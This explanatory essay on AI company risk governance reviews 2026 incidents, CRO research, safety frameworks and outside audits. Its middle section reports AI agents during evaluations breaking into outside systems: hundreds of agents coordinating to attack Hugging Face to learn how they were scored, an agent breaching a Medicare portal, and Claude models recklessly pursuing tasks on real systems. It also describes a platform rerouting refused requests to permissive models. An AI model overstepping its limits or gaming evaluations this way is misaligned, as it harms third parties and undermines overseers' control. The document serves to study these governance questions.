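In May 2026, an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave hidden access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set it up to redirect requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended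 harm, and such research can also help develop vaccines.

Even if the fictional CRO had won the argument and the company had built excellent safeguards, the terrorists might have gone to a competitor. The NCSC found that attackers were also using cheap open models, which people can run on their own computers, where a developer's account bans have no effect.

Strong safeguards can still help. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its more capable models, so the researcher had to use older or weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these gave only limited help. Almost none of the misuse described in its 2026 account involved its most capable models, which had stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was assessing its own defenses.

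### Break-ins with no malicious user

In 2026, AI companies' own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into outside systems, although nobody had asked them to do harm. Nothing like this happens in the story, where the company tests the last model without incident and the danger comes from customers after release.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

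An OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November report in Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay resembles the silence in the story, although the public in the story hears about the bank hack promptly.

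Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

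Misuse safeguards like those the CRO wanted are designed to stop people with bad intentions, so they would have done little here. Preventing such incidents requires secure test environments and models that stop when they encounter signs of a real victim. The incidents also fit the paper's "accidental" label better than its own story does, because nobody intended the break-ins.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on that claim. The fictional company is never sued, but if it were, the CRO's two warnings would be important evidence that its executives could have foreseen the theft.

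### A company that did delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This is close to what the CRO asks for, but the CRO asks after the bank hack, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

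The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now runs, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Such a short delay is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its announcement does not bind its competitors.

The estimate is evidence against the delay as a way to slow AI development as a whole. But the CRO only wants to give one company's safeguards time to catch up with its next model. The delay still provides six weeks for that, although six weeks may not be enough.

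The release pause is closer than the training delay to what the CRO requested, and the 2-to-3-day estimate does not cover the pause. Anthropic has made general release depend on better misuse filters, a condition nobody in the story proposes. Its leaders still decide when the filters are good enough, and they can change their minds.

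## The paper's remedies and what has been adopted since 2023

The story ends with the theft of the secrets, and Hendrycks and colleagues then list ten ways AI companies could become safer. Six of these relate to the plot. Companies could have the chief risk officer review decisions to train or deploy a model, create an internal audit team that reports to the board, produce evidence of safety before training starts, hire outside red teams (testers who look for ways to make a system do harm), release models in stages, and layer several defenses so that no single failure leads to catastrophe.

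None of the ten remedies deals with the non-disparagement agreement. The paper says that researchers would ideally speak publicly about the most serious risks, but it proposes nothing that would have freed the fictional CRO to do so.

### Where the remedies would enter the plot

Requiring evidence of safety before training would change the story the most, because both meetings are about whether to train a model. The other executives would have to show that the next model is safe, with grounded predictions of its abilities and a plan for monitoring it, instead of the CRO having to show that it is dangerous. A promise that the safeguards will improve by the release date would not be enough. But somebody would have to judge the evidence, and the executive team already believes its safeguards work.

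Outside red teams could have changed the first release. The bank hacker was fairly inexperienced, so professional testers would have had a good chance of finding the same weakness first. Their results would also have given the CRO better evidence than a limited evaluation. Still, the executives later treated a real attack as minor and made only a narrow fix, and they might have responded to a bad test result the same way.

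With a staged release, the company could have offered each model first to a small group of vetted customers, which might have kept out both the hacker and the terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest holding back more powerful models until current ones "have proven to be safe over time". The CEO would say that the last model had passed this test because the bank hack failed, so the rule works only if the company decides beforehand what would count as failing the test.

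An internal audit team would have mattered most after the bank hack. It could have told the board that the company had fixed one symptom but not the cause, though this would have helped only if the board wanted to know.

Layered defenses are less reliable against attackers than against accidents. If a company has three layers that each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets through. But someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a trick that defeats one layer may defeat the others too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, criticizes the "Swiss cheese" picture of layered defenses that Hendrycks and his co-authors use for assuming that failures are random. Monitoring that cuts off a user after a few suspicious attempts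 would help more than another filter of the same kind.

### A risk officer without a veto

The fictional company already has a CRO who reviews its training decisions, so the story shows one of the paper's own remedies failing. Hendrycks and colleagues want important decisions to be "carefully reviewed by the company's CRO", but do not say the CRO should be able to block those decisions.

A veto alone might not have changed the story's ending. The CRO signs off at the first meeting, so would not have used a veto there. A veto at the second meeting could have forced a delay, but the company could then have looked for a more agreeable CRO, as it does anyway. A CRO with a veto also needs protection from dismissal, which is why the Basel Committee's rule that the board must approve any change of CRO matters so much.

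The evidence that chief risk officers (CROs) reduce risk comes mostly from outside the technology industry. Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim that a CRO can help by citing *The impact of chief risk officer appointments on firm risk* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2022), which followed 435 publicly listed firms over time. The study examined both risk and efficiency, since a CRO may prevent losses but also add bureaucracy. It measured risk to the firm, whereas the fictional company's decisions mainly endanger other people. A CRO who protects the company's finances will not necessarily protect those people.

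Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, compared American banks' share returns and return on equity during the 2008 financial crisis. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose CRO reported to the CEO or someone else. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using measures such as the CRO's pay relative to the CEO's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had less extreme losses during it.

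Both results fit the view that the CRO in the story needed someone above the CEO to appeal to. But they are correlations, and a cautious bank may be more likely both to give its CRO a strong position and to avoid bad loans. The banks also had a financial reason to listen to their CROs, because any losses would be the banks' own.

Kroll and colleagues describe how having a risk department did not save Silicon Valley Bank. The department ran a stress test that revealed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run on its deposits destroyed it.

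The paper's own remedy is for an organization to agree in advance that certain warnings will be decisive, so that nobody has to argue the case again each time. Large technology companies already do something similar to keep their websites running. They limit how much a service may fail, and if it exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually override the delay, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. If the company in the story had set a similar limit on hacking ability before the first model, the CRO could have cited it at the second meeting rather than offering only an opinion. These limits work for websites partly because companies lose money when their services go down. Companies have a weaker incentive to prevent misuse.

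### Can culture prevent a disaster?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. On this view, good management makes such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.

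Other researchers, beginning with a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied high reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Air traffic control systems and aircraft carriers are the usual examples. Their staff report small mistakes, study near misses and expect surprises. The researchers concluded that organizations can manage even complex, tightly coupled systems safely for long periods.

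A long safe record does not settle the dispute, because Perrow could reply that the accident has not happened yet, and the record is unsurprising if researchers chose the organization for it. High reliability organizations also get to practice. Air traffic controllers handle similar flights every day, while an AI company's next model may have abilities that none of its staff have dealt with before.

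Hendrycks and colleagues draw on both sides of the debate. They accept that accidents are inevitable but argue that a well-run organization can stop them from growing into catastrophes. This position is coherent. They also say that the practices of high reliability organizations are not a panacea.

Perrow's theory explains little of what goes wrong at the fictional company. The CRO warns twice about the main danger, and the executives' decision to go ahead does not depend on any obscure interaction between parts. Tight coupling does describe the ending, because the secrets spread before anyone can contain the breach. Staged release would loosen that coupling by giving the company time to notice misuse while few people have access.

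Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something a company can install, like an operating system. Culture can make it acceptable to object, but objecting changes the outcome only if the person has protection and influence over the decision. The fictional company tolerates the CRO's dissent and then ignores it, which supports their point. They disagree with Hendrycks about existential risk from AI, an idea they reject, and they cite earlier work he co-wrote as wrongly treating AI as too novel for traditional ideas about safety. Their advice about organizations does not depend on that dispute.

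### Rules for every company

Even if one company had an excellent safety culture, the terrorists could still use a rival's model. In their chapter on the AI race, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a company with rigorous procedures may fall behind faster competitors unless regulation holds all of them to the same standard. Kroll and colleagues likewise conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside the company.

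The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed that year, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, companies should assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks. A CRO, for example, might do the monitoring. This person should not also run research or product development, and the chapter does not give the CRO a veto.

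The code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions, surveying them anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against workers who take information about serious risks to the authorities. The fictional company would pass the first, because the CRO challenges colleagues freely.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals more directly with the CRO's silence. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass reports on to their officers and directors.

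A CRO in California could therefore have gone to the attorney general despite the non-disparagement agreement, though the law does not give the same protection for speaking to the press. It is also unclear whether the law would cover this warning. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with nuclear or biological weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The CRO warned about people using a model to hack, which might not fit either category.

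The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fit the story better. It would protect workers anywhere in the United States who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial danger to public safety or national security. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Federal law could also weaken state protections. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. It would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing.

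### What twelve companies promise

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn mainly from high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

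| What the framework should contain | Companies scoring 10% or lower | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | 8 | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 9 | 50% (Microsoft) |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 9 | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| Risk culture | 8 | 75% (NVIDIA) |
| Evidence that misuse safeguards are sufficient | 6 | 25% (six companies) |
| Outside verification of misuse safeguards | 10 | 25% (OpenAI and G42) |

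A few companies promised checks that the fictional company lacks. OpenAI's framework let a board committee review management's decisions and let the board reverse them, which would have given the CRO somewhere to appeal. Anthropic's framework included an officer who approves training and deployment decisions, a channel for anonymous reports, and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, much like the executive who says the company is already doing more than its rivals.

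These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company may do more or less than it publicly promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its testing, despite having promised to share such results. The risk culture scores are especially weak evidence, since Anthropic's half marks rested on mandatory security training. The documents also change. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the rated version of its document and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

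Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises less is less likely to be fined.

### What an outside check can establish

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

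The fictional CEO would have benefited from a reviewer who drew that distinction. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, its record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. The CRO makes nearly the same argument at the first meeting, but does so as a colleague who is outnumbered.

The review also shows why access matters. Examples that METR saw, but that Anthropic had left out of the public version, suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning more easily than its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

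METR had better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could still make redactions, but METR could disclose whether any of them mattered to its conclusions. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

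Neither review covers the misuse in the story or gives METR the power to stop a release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors can yet verify much about the risk of losing control of AI, because companies rarely make precise claims and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Misuse safeguards should be easier to check, since testers can try to get past them and count how often they succeed.

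In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of whole companies, including how they make safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. They also want a serious incident to trigger a new review, with the full report going to the board. The bank hack would probably have triggered one, giving the directors an independent account of it before the executives met to discuss the next model.
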